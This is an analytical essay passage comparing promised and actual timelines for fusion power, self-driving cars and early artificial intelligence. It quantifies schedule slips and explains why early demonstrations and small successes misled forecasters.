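A rough check is to compare the programme's progress with the money it received. By 1990 the United States had spent about $8 billion of the $33 billion that the 1976 plan still required, both in 1990 dollars. On the reference budget, it would have spent that share by about 1984 and been a year from completing an ignition test reactor, but American physicists were still designing one in 1990. Low budgets probably explain some of this shortfall in progress, since a poorly funded programme spends much of its money on keeping existing laboratories open.

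My reading of this evidence would be too confident if it gave the two causes percentages, but the order seems fairly clear.

Congress provided too little money to meet the 1998 date, and the record of the machines that were funded suggests that the program would have missed it even with the full reference budget, though by less.

### ITER's moving schedule

ITER is a test case with steadier funding. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed it in 1985, and seven partners, including the EU, China and Japan, formally founded it in 2006. It is under construction in southern France. It is meant to reach a *Q* of 10, producing 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for 400 seconds. It will not generate electricity. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* gives its successive dates.

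| Schedule | First operation | Full plasma current | Deuterium-tritium fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2011 delay | 2016 | | |
| 2011 | 2019 | | |
| 2012 | 2020 | | |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |

Between 2011 and 2024, ITER's scheduled date of first operation moved from 2016 to 2034. The date slipped 18 years over a 13-year period, a slip rate of about 1.4, so the scheduled start was five years away in 2011 and ten years away in 2024.

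But the milestone also changed. The "first plasma" planned for 2025 would have been a brief test before engineers went back to installing shielding and the exhaust system. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, called the test "rather symbolic". Under the 2024 schedule, the machine will start with many more of its systems in place.

The date for deuterium-tritium fuel is a fairer measure because its meaning stayed the same. That date and the date for full plasma current both moved back four years between 2016 and 2024, a slip rate of 0.5. If the fuel date kept slipping at that rate, the 15 years remaining in 2024 would take 30, and ITER would first burn tritium in 2054. One revision is weak evidence for such a projection, and the early signs since then are better. In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of the reactor vessel's nine sections almost six months ahead of schedule, according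 to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). ITER (2026) reported that the project's council was still working to the 2024 schedule at its June meeting.

ITER's delays came mainly from problems in manufacturing and organisation, though more money might have helped with some of them. The pandemic disrupted suppliers, engineers found cracks in cooling pipes, and the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly over radiation shielding. In 2014, an independent review had already found the project in "a malaise" and called for a management overhaul. ITER has yet to make a plasma, so none of these delays came from a surprise in plasma physics.

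### Is fusion always thirty years away?

The old joke implies that fusion's slip rate is 1. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested this by collecting 45 publications from the mid-1980s to 2022 that estimated how many years away fusion was. They summarise the results as four waiting times, which are easier to compare as calendar dates.

| Year | Estimated wait | Implied date | Slip rate since the row above |
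|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 | |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 | 1.9 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 | 0.95 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 | 0 |

In these figures, the predicted date for fusion power slipped by more than a year per year in the 1990s and by about a year per year in the 2000s, then stopped slipping. Takeda and colleagues conclude that progress is accelerating and that the joke about fusion always being decades away is wrong.

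The data are too weak for that. The four numbers match a curve fitted to the estimates for a first demonstration plant. The sample has no such estimate between 1989 and 2000, so the figure for 1993 is an interpolation. About a dozen of the 45 entries are also versions of the joke. One writer's remark that fusion "has been 50 years away since I was a boy" counts as a forecast of 50 years, as does a book written partly to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away. Takeda and colleagues defend this on the grounds that people who repeat the number probably share the sentiment, but sharing it is different from predicting a date.

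They also fitted straight lines, which show the expected wait shrinking by 2.5 to 4.3 years per decade. This would put the slip rate between about 0.6 and 0.75, but neither trend is statistically significant. Even if the expected wait had never changed, trends this strong would appear by chance about 21% of the time for demonstration plants and 17% for commercial ones. The curves fit better and are statistically significant, so opinion may well have become more pessimistic around 2000 and more optimistic later. But the sample can't rule out the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away, partly because it includes the joke itself among the predictions.

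### Ignition and the private companies

NIF has improved a good deal since 2022. Its best shot, in April 2025, released 8.6 megajoules from about 2 megajoules of laser light. Holdren estimates that this energy would generate about 5 megajoules of electricity, roughly an eightieth of what the shot consumed. NIF fires at most about two shots a day, while a power plant would need around ten a second, more than 400,000 times as many. Each pellet cost about $10,000 when he last checked, and a plant could afford only a few cents for each.

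Private investors now supply much of the money that governments did not. Fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, against $3.3 billion in all of 2025, according to figures cited by nuclear-news. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 industry survey in which three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power in the 2030s.

Helion, a company in Washington state, gave much earlier dates. It first said that its Polaris prototype could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024, and that its first commercial plant, Orion, would supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) found that the company had since weakened both goals. Polaris now only has to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which doesn't have to exceed what the machine uses. Orion is to "begin initial operations" in 2028, a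 phrase Helion does not define, and an executive has acknowledged that the plant won't reach full power before 2029 or 2030.

Orion's headline date is still 2028, so a slip rate calculated from it would be zero. ITER's date moved later, but its milestone also became more demanding, so its slip rate overstates the delay.

Helion's physics is also in dispute. Timothée Nicolas, a plasma physicist, calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably couldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner, another plasma physicist, doubts that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than its electrons, as the design requires. Helion replies that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates assume, and that it will do so before the nuclei cool.

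Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from MIT, may provide the better test of whether money was the obstacle. It reports total funding of $4 billion (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026) and is building a tokamak called SPARC to pass breakeven with stronger superconducting magnets. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) makes the company's case that SPARC will be the second machine, after NIF, to get more fusion energy out than went into heating the fuel. In 2021 the company was aiming for 2025, but in August 2026 its chief executive described SPARC as "about 80% complete", according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026). So a well-funded project with a fairly conventional design has already missed its first date, though by far less than the public programmes did.

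Even if SPARC reaches breakeven, the problems that worry Holdren most would remain. Neutrons would weaken the reactor's structure and make it radioactive, perhaps so quickly that replacing parts would make the plant uneconomic, and nobody has run a tritium supply on the necessary scale. He would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050, although he says he has not followed the field closely since 2017. Feore points out that the European Commission's fusion strategy, from December 2026, sets a 2034 deadline for having rules and financing in place so that companies can build plants, but that the Commission has not set a target for generating electricity.

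## A working demonstration and a dependable service: self-driving cars

Nobody has yet built a fusion plant that supplies electricity, but self-driving cars worked in early demonstrations. Google began the project that became the company Waymo in 2009, and by the end of 2010 its cars had completed ten 100-mile routes, picked by Google's founders, without a person taking over. Ten years later, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. In between, carmakers, technology companies and governments announced many target dates for self-driving cars and missed nearly all of them.

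### The promised dates

| Who, and when | The promise | The position at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder, 2012 | Ordinary people can experience the cars within five years | Some Phoenix residents had rides, with an employee at the wheel |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan sold driver assistance that needed an attentive driver |
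| Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary, 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world by 2025 | Driverless taxis ran mainly in some American and Chinese cities |
| Ford, 2016 | A high-volume taxi with no steering wheel in 2021 | No such car; Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | People drove nearly all of them, and Lyft had sold its self-driving unit |
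| General Motors, 2017 | A large taxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise had no public service |
| Philip Hammond, UK finance minister, 2017 | Fully driverless cars on British roads by 2021 | None in service; Parliament passed the law to allow them in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Over a million cars able to work as robotaxis in 2020 | None |

Brin's milestone was the easiest, since a single ride might satisfy it. Lyft's milestone required driverless cars that were safe, cheap and common enough to replace most of its drivers. Most of these dates were sales promises, so they are poor evidence of what the engineers privately expected.

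The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), none of them came true on time or has come true since. The list isn't a fair sample of forecasts, because Brooks uses it to illustrate hype, and some of his verdicts depend on a strict definition of "driverless". Still, the errors were all too optimistic.

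### A pessimist keeps score

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. He explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) that he made them because he saw an immense amount of hype about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year.

| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | Position in November 2026 |
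|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Public service in the Phoenix suburbs since 2020 |
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | None |
| A large city district that bans human drivers | 2027 | None |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo operates in 13 to 15 areas |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major city | 2032 | Something close to this in San Francisco since 2024 |

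In his latest scoring, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks declares the fifty-city prediction safe eighteen months early. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten during 2026 and did not see how it could then quintuple in a year. Waymo has grown faster than that. In November, Aguilar Prieto (2026) counted 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, while Potter counted 15 in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo would still have to more than triple in about a year to reach fifty before 2028, so Brooks will probably be right.

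A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date given, though. Brooks's prediction about the freeway lane holds as long as nobody builds one, and it would also have held if he had written 2050. His record therefore shows only whether he was too pessimistic, and only for things that have happened.

Brooks's most important prediction about self-driving cars turned out to be too pessimistic. In January 2024, soon after California ordered Cruise's cars off the road, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that skeptics might feel validated. Brooks noted that a go-anywhere taxi service had looked close "until the dirty laundry came out". A year later he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had described, "8 years earlier than I predicted".

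He doesn't count this as a miss, because remote staff help the cars. But for the fifty-city prediction he agreed to count services with remote operators. If he applied that looser rule to San Francisco, his date would be eight years too late. General Motors had promised a big-city service for 2019, about five years too early, so the best-known pessimist would have missed by more than the company did.

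### Why one good drive shows so little

A demonstration has to work once, on a route that the engineers choose, and they can try again if it fails. Suppose a car needs rescuing at random, on average once every 100 miles. It has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-mile route without help, so a team will usually be able to film a successful run within three attempts. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June 2026. At one rescue per 100 miles, that fleet would need more than 40,000 rescues a week.

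Getting from the first car to the second is slow because the remaining failures come from many different causes, each of them rare. Here is an invented car with three groups of problems:

| Situations the car can't handle | How often each one comes up | Failures from the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 common ones | once in 1,000 miles | 1 per 100 miles |
| 100 uncommon ones | once in 100,000 miles | 1 per 1,000 miles |
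| 1,000 rare ones | once in 10 million miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |

Fixing the ten common situations removes about 90% of the failures. Removing 90% of the rest takes a hundred fixes, and removing 90% of what then remains takes a thousand. Engineers also have to find each problem before they can fix it, and a car could drive for several human lifetimes without meeting a particular situation from the bottom row.

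In practice the work does not have to grow this fast, because a company can add cars, simulate rare events and train software that handles many similar situations at once. If those improvements make the team about ten times more productive at each stage, each tenfold cut in failures takes about as long as the one before.

Even then, early progress is misleading. Suppose each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes two years. American driving kills someone roughly once every 100 million miles. Going from one failure in 100 miles to one in 100 million takes six cuts, or twelve years. After the first two years, the car fails 90% less often and looks nearly finished, but ten years of work remain.

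### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

A company also has to show that its car is good enough, which may take longer than making it so. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND paper by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how much driving this would require, starting from the 2013 death rate on American roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Call the chance of a death in any one mile *F*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which for a very small *F* is almost exactly *e*^(−*Fn*). A car as dangerous as the average human driver could cover a long distance without killing anyone, just by luck. To be 95% confident that a car is no worse than that, the distance has to be long enough that such luck has only a 5% chance:

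*e*^(−*Fn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20) / *F* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles without a death needed to show that their fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so comparing their rates takes less driving. Showing that the cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that they are no worse.

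| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the mileage in the last row, a car that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of passing. A car only 5% better at avoiding deaths would need 215 billion miles.

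*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* disputes the common interpretation of these figures, that nobody could ever test a self-driving car. It says a car ten times safer than human drivers would need much less test driving, although the first cars are unlikely to be that good. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of completing the 275-million-mile test without a death, compared with 9% for a car that is 20% safer and 74% for one that is ten times safer.

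RAND's calculation also leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that this is unrealistic because nobody would put a car on the road without already having good reasons to trust it. Miles of safe driving add to that confidence. He and his colleagues still found that strong claims are hard to prove, and that the result depends heavily on how much confidence the developers could justify beforehand.

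Putting many cars on the road would accumulate the required miles quickly. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculates that 10,000 cars would need just six weeks. But a regulator would have to allow a large fleet before the evidence for its safety exists. The usual solution is to expand the fleet gradually, which takes years that an engineer will miss by estimating only how long the software will take to write.

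### Waymo's record by late 2026

Waymo took until 2026 to cover RAND's distance. The company says it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) put the total above 300 million by late October. Waymo still makes no statistical claim about deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles in the areas where it operates.

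Its figures for injuries are much stronger. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. They were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Companies report trivial scrapes that human drivers would never mention, so the researchers kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and 81% below for injury crashes. The results varied by city, with rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

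The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. The study covers no freeway driving, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and Waymo's cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. The second limit probably matters, since Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag, which happen whether or not anyone is inside, are also down by 82%. This makes it hard to attribute most of the improvement to empty cars.

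Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week by its own count (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), and California's data show about 357,000 a week in that state in September. The service may be far from profitable. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, though that division also includes other businesses (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

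Self-driving cars still have trouble with rare situations. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. It had begun offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, but suspended them in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones. It made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. The problem recurred on 5 November, when three cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide.

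A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different weakness. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. RAND's calculation treats each mile as an independent risk, but a power cut can stop hundreds of cars at once. Few if any of those cars crashed, so this kind of failure barely shows up in the injury statistics.

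No other American company is close. Tesla started a service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Musk said in October that the fleet would grow from about 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year, but a month later he said instead that it would double. By Brooks's account, Tesla's taxis in mid-2026 still had a human driver inside or in a car following behind. Amazon's Zoox runs cars with no steering wheel in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In China, Baidu began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in 2022, and it reported more than 250,000 such rides a week in late 2025.

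### What caused the delay?

Regulation does not explain much of the early delay. Arizona welcomed self-driving cars from 2015 with few restrictions, but Waymo did not open a driverless service there until 2020. Regulators have more influence now that the cars work, as California's freeway ban shows, but the state imposed that ban because the cars kept making the same mistake.

Accidents removed competitors. Uber stopped testing for months after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and it sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her along the road. California withdrew Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about what happened. Cruise's owner, General Motors, suspended the service and then shut it down in December 2024. The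 loss of Cruise probably slowed the spread of driverless taxis to other cities, but Waymo was already running in San Francisco and continued to operate there.

Investors also withdrew money, as Ford did from Argo AI. Companies mostly gave up after their target dates had passed, so the withdrawals look more like a result of the delay than its cause. Waymo is the best test, because it had a rich parent company throughout and no accident shut it down. It still needed eleven years to reach a public driverless service and about fifteen to open one to everyone in San Francisco. Most of the delay in those first services was therefore technical, including the time needed to prove the cars were safe.

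### Does a car with remote helpers drive itself?

Brooks argues that nobody has delivered what the industry promised, because Waymo depends on three groups of people outside the car. Customer agents answer passengers. Remote staff advise a car that is stuck, for example by telling it to ignore a dead traffic light. Gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, agrees. "It is not autonomous driving," he told Sataua, though he calls it highly automated.

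Waymo answers that remote staff give the car extra information in unusual situations, and that an outside audit found its system autonomous by industry standards. IIHS also classifies the cars as Level 4, which means they do all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions. Brooks accepts that remote advice is different from a driver taking back control, but he thinks Level 4 was supposed to need no such help.

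How much this matters depends on how often the cars need help, which the companies don't publish. Brooks thinks it is every few miles. If it is every five miles and each request takes a person thirty seconds, 4 million miles a week would produce 800,000 requests and about 6,700 hours of work, enough for around 170 full-time staff. Taxi drivers completing two rides an hour would need 250,000 hours to provide half a million rides, or more than 6,000 full-time jobs. So even frequent help would take only a small fraction of the hours that driving would, although the power cut showed that a company needs enough staff for its worst day.

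On those numbers, it seems reasonable to say that Waymo has built a taxi with nobody driving it. Its taxis still need human help, so a forecast of self-driving "without human intervention" has not yet come true.

### How late each milestone came

| Milestone | Promised for | Reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless ride open to the public somewhere | 2017 (Brin) | 2020 | 3 years |
| A driverless taxi service open to everyone in a dense city | 2019 (General Motors) | 2024 | 5 years |
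| Driverless taxis in high volume | 2021 (Ford) | 2025 or 2026, depending on what counts as high | 4 or 5 years |
| Most of a large ride-hailing company's trips | 2021 (Lyft) | not yet | at least 5 years |
| A self-driving car that anyone can buy | 2020 (Nissan) | not yet | at least 6 years |

These dates include services that use remote help and milestones reached by a different company from the one that made the promise. Ford and General Motors have both cancelled their own robotaxi projects, so an investor who relied on either company's promise would have fared much worse than a five-year delay suggests.

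Privately owned self-driving cars are the furthest behind. They are also the hardest to develop, because buyers expect them to work on any road. A taxi company can choose cities without much snow, stay off freeways until it is ready, and send someone out when a car gets stuck.

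## Forecasts with no measure of the remaining distance: early AI

The founders of artificial intelligence could list what their programs did, but they couldn't tell how much of intelligence the list covered. By contrast, fusion physicists can calculate how far a plasma is from breakeven, and a self-driving car company can count the miles between failures.

The field takes its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). The four proposers wanted ten people to spend two months of 1956 working out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could solve at the time, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these that summer.

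Armstrong and colleagues call the Dartmouth proposal wildly inaccurate, but they think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate of its day, because the proposers had a good record of reducing complicated problems to simple models. The proposal's wording promised only an advance, but John McCarthy seems to have hoped for more. Fifty years later, he said the workshop had not lived up to his expectations because AI was harder than the proposers had thought. Machines that could discuss almost any subject in ordinary language arrived in the 2020s.

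### What the pioneers predicted

Herbert Simon's chess prediction was one of four in a 1957 talk that he wrote with his colleague Allen Newell, published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints much of the talk. Simon admitted that successful programs of the kind he meant were "still very few". One found proofs of theorems, one learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, and one composed music. He and Newell based their predictions, all for the next ten years, on these examples and the speed of the research.

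Broader claims followed. In 1960 Simon said that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. People usually quote this sentence from *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965). Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In *Computation* (Minsky, 1967), he was convinced that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines.

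| Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | Arguably 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra |
| Critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | No clear date, since it depends on the critics |
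| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs or statements about them (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Machines can do any work a man can do (Simon) | 1980, or 1985 counting from the book | Not yet, especially for physical work |
| Machines may surpass people in general intelligence (Minsky, 1961) | 2016, when Minsky died | Not by then |
| Few areas of intellect remain beyond machines (Minsky, 1967) | 1990s | Not by then, but arguable by 2026 |

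Simon's 1960 claim is less extreme in context. Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to list work where people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, including some rough manual jobs, operating earth-moving equipment, and services that require face-to-face contact. That list has proved much more accurate than his twenty-year forecast.

Simon never gave up the four predictions of 1957. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange with a computer scientist, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is defensible for the predictions about chess and theorems only if the dates don't matter.

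The most extreme quotation from the period is probably unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser could not find a copy, but he found other reasons to distrust the article. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, Brad Darrach, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could explore the moon for months on its own, when the actual robot could barely travel down a straight corridor. The quotation should not count as a failed forecast, and Minsky's genuine statement from 1967 is optimistic enough to illustrate the same point.

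Many of their colleagues were more cautious. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that AI researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" about what they expected to do. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years, the kind of forecast that made the field notorious, while 32% expected it in twenty to fifty years and 42% later than that.

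### Why small successes misled

Many early programs solved problems by search, which means trying sequences of steps until one works. If a program has *b* choices at each step and the solution takes *d* steps, there are *b*^*d* sequences to try, and this exponential growth in *d* is called the combinatorial explosion.

Suppose the roof-repairing robot has ten possible actions at each step, and a 1960s computer can check 1,000 sequences a second. Good rules of thumb, or heuristics, might let the computer consider only three of those actions at each step.

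| Steps in the repair | Time with 10 choices per step | Time with 3 choices per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 seconds | a quarter of a second |
| 10 | 116 days | 1 minute |
| 15 | 32,000 years | 4 hours |
| 30 | 3 × 10¹⁹ years | 6,500 years |

If a robot has ten choices at each step, checking every fifteen-step plan takes ten billion times as much work as checking every five-step plan. A computer a thousand times faster would add only three steps. A team that doesn't account for this might think a robot that can plan five steps is a third of the way to planning fifteen.

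The pioneers knew that blind search was hopeless for large problems. The Dartmouth proposal calls trying every possible answer inefficient, and Simon and Newell's whole programme was about heuristics. But heuristics were encouraging because, as the right-hand column of the table shows, they turn 32,000 years into an afternoon, and the explosion returns only when someone tries a longer problem. Heuristics also had to suit the particular problem, as the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report* notes, so success on one did not carry over to the next.

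Chess made the difficulty easy to miss. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, a paper first presented in 1949, Claude Shannon recommended the game because it has exact rules and a clear goal, and because people generally believed that playing it well required thinking. Some early researchers went further and believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellect. Shannon estimated that a perfect player would have to examine 10¹²⁰ games. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the chess program that Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had running in 1959 took more than an hour per move.

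When IBM's Deep Blue finally beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, it relied on much faster search and could do nothing except play chess. Beating the champion therefore didn't require general intelligence, although it was supposed to show that general intelligence was near.

The pioneers also judged how hard a task was for a machine by how hard it was for a person. Understanding an English sentence was a much harder problem for computers than the advanced mathematics they could already do, but the pioneers expected it to be easier because any child can understand a sentence, while only highly trained people can do the mathematics. Researchers now call this mismatch Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Abstract reasoning takes relatively little computation, while seeing and moving take a great deal.

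Hardware was a further problem, and the pioneers underestimated it. The Dartmouth proposal names "our inability to write programs" as the major obstacle, rather than a lack of machine capacity. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory, enough for about three pages of text. In 1961 Minsky doubted that the 701's successor, the IBM 704, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, but he still thought it possible. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. By the arithmetic above, that extra speed would extend a search with ten choices at each step by only six steps, so the programs of the 1960s needed different methods as well as better machines.

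Without a way to measure progress, forecasters could honestly give only very wide ranges. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force estimate that machines would do little militarily useful thinking alone before 1980. That left about fifteen years to benefit from people and computers working closely together, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI would take five to 500 years and needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. These ranges are almost useless for planning, but they reflect what anyone knew at the time better than Simon's ten-year forecast did.

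### The critics and their own mistakes

Machine translation was the first part of the field to be formally audited. US defence, intelligence and science agencies had funded the research for about a decade when they asked for a review, which the engineer John Pierce chaired. Pierce was already a sceptic. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy told him that his picture of what computers could do was almost completely false, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted".

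In a draft of the committee's findings, Pierce (1965) wrote that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that there was no immediate prospect of one. He cited as evidence a Georgetown University project that had failed to do so after eight years. The final report, ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), explains well why people had expected more. Small experiments and miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive", because the real problems appeared only with a large grammar, dictionary and body of text.

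The committee recommended spending less on short-term translation work, but it wanted research to continue and proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. Most readers took only the advice to spend less. According to one textbook, the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects, though Nelson (1967) found a few American institutions still working on the problem, including the CIA.

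ALPAC was right about scale and right that useful machine translation was not close. It hoped that computers would help linguists write and test detailed theories of grammar and meaning, but the translation systems that eventually worked well learned mostly from huge collections of text, with little help from such theories. ALPAC also judged the technology as a substitute for professional translators, and thought there were already too many of them for the available work. Most people who have since used free machine translation would never have hired a translator.

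The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND. He described a repeating pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulties, and then disappointment. He argued that people use context and unconscious perception to deal with ambiguity, and that the programs of the day had nothing equivalent. Muehlhauser read the paper expecting to dislike it and concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely responded to it, and often misrepresented it when they did.

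But Dreyfus also wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that in the long run people should think about "non-digital automata". Muehlhauser takes Dreyfus's remarks about digital computers to refer to computers programmed with 1960s methods. Armstrong and colleagues think the text claims more than that and count it as a failed prediction. I find the second reading fairer because someone who took Dreyfus's advice in 1965 would have stopped working on the machines that eventually succeeded.

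<br>

Britain's review came from another outsider, the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who spent two months on it. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, mainly the building of robots. He found some respectable progress in automation and brain modelling, though translation and speech recognition had been very disappointing. He thought the bridge had achieved even less and had no good reason to exist. He attributed much of the disappointment to the combinatorial explosion. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

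Lighthill also forecast that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the robot-building work meant to connect automation with brain modelling. When that period ended in about 1998, researchers were still building robots and AI was still a single field. Lighthill had found chess programs no better than amateurs, but one had since beaten the world champion.

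Shannon has a better record than any of these critics, although he helped write the Dartmouth proposal. In 1961 he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a computer whose components worked in groups, with no single component having a simple function. This fairly describes a modern neural network, although today's networks run on conventional digital chips. In 1963 he said he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets in the next decade or two. He also thought machines that outsmarted people were a long way off, but gave no date for them.

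### Forecasting from hardware

After the early 1970s, few experts publicly predicted human-level AI. The AI boom of the 1980s was mostly in expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow job. One such program saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. Senior researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn that inflated expectations could end in disaster.

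The search behind the largest collection of AI forecasts found only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. All three extrapolated computer power rather than relying on a sense of how research was going. Moravec estimated how many calculations a second the human brain performs, then extended the trend in computing costs to predict when a machine that fast would be affordable.

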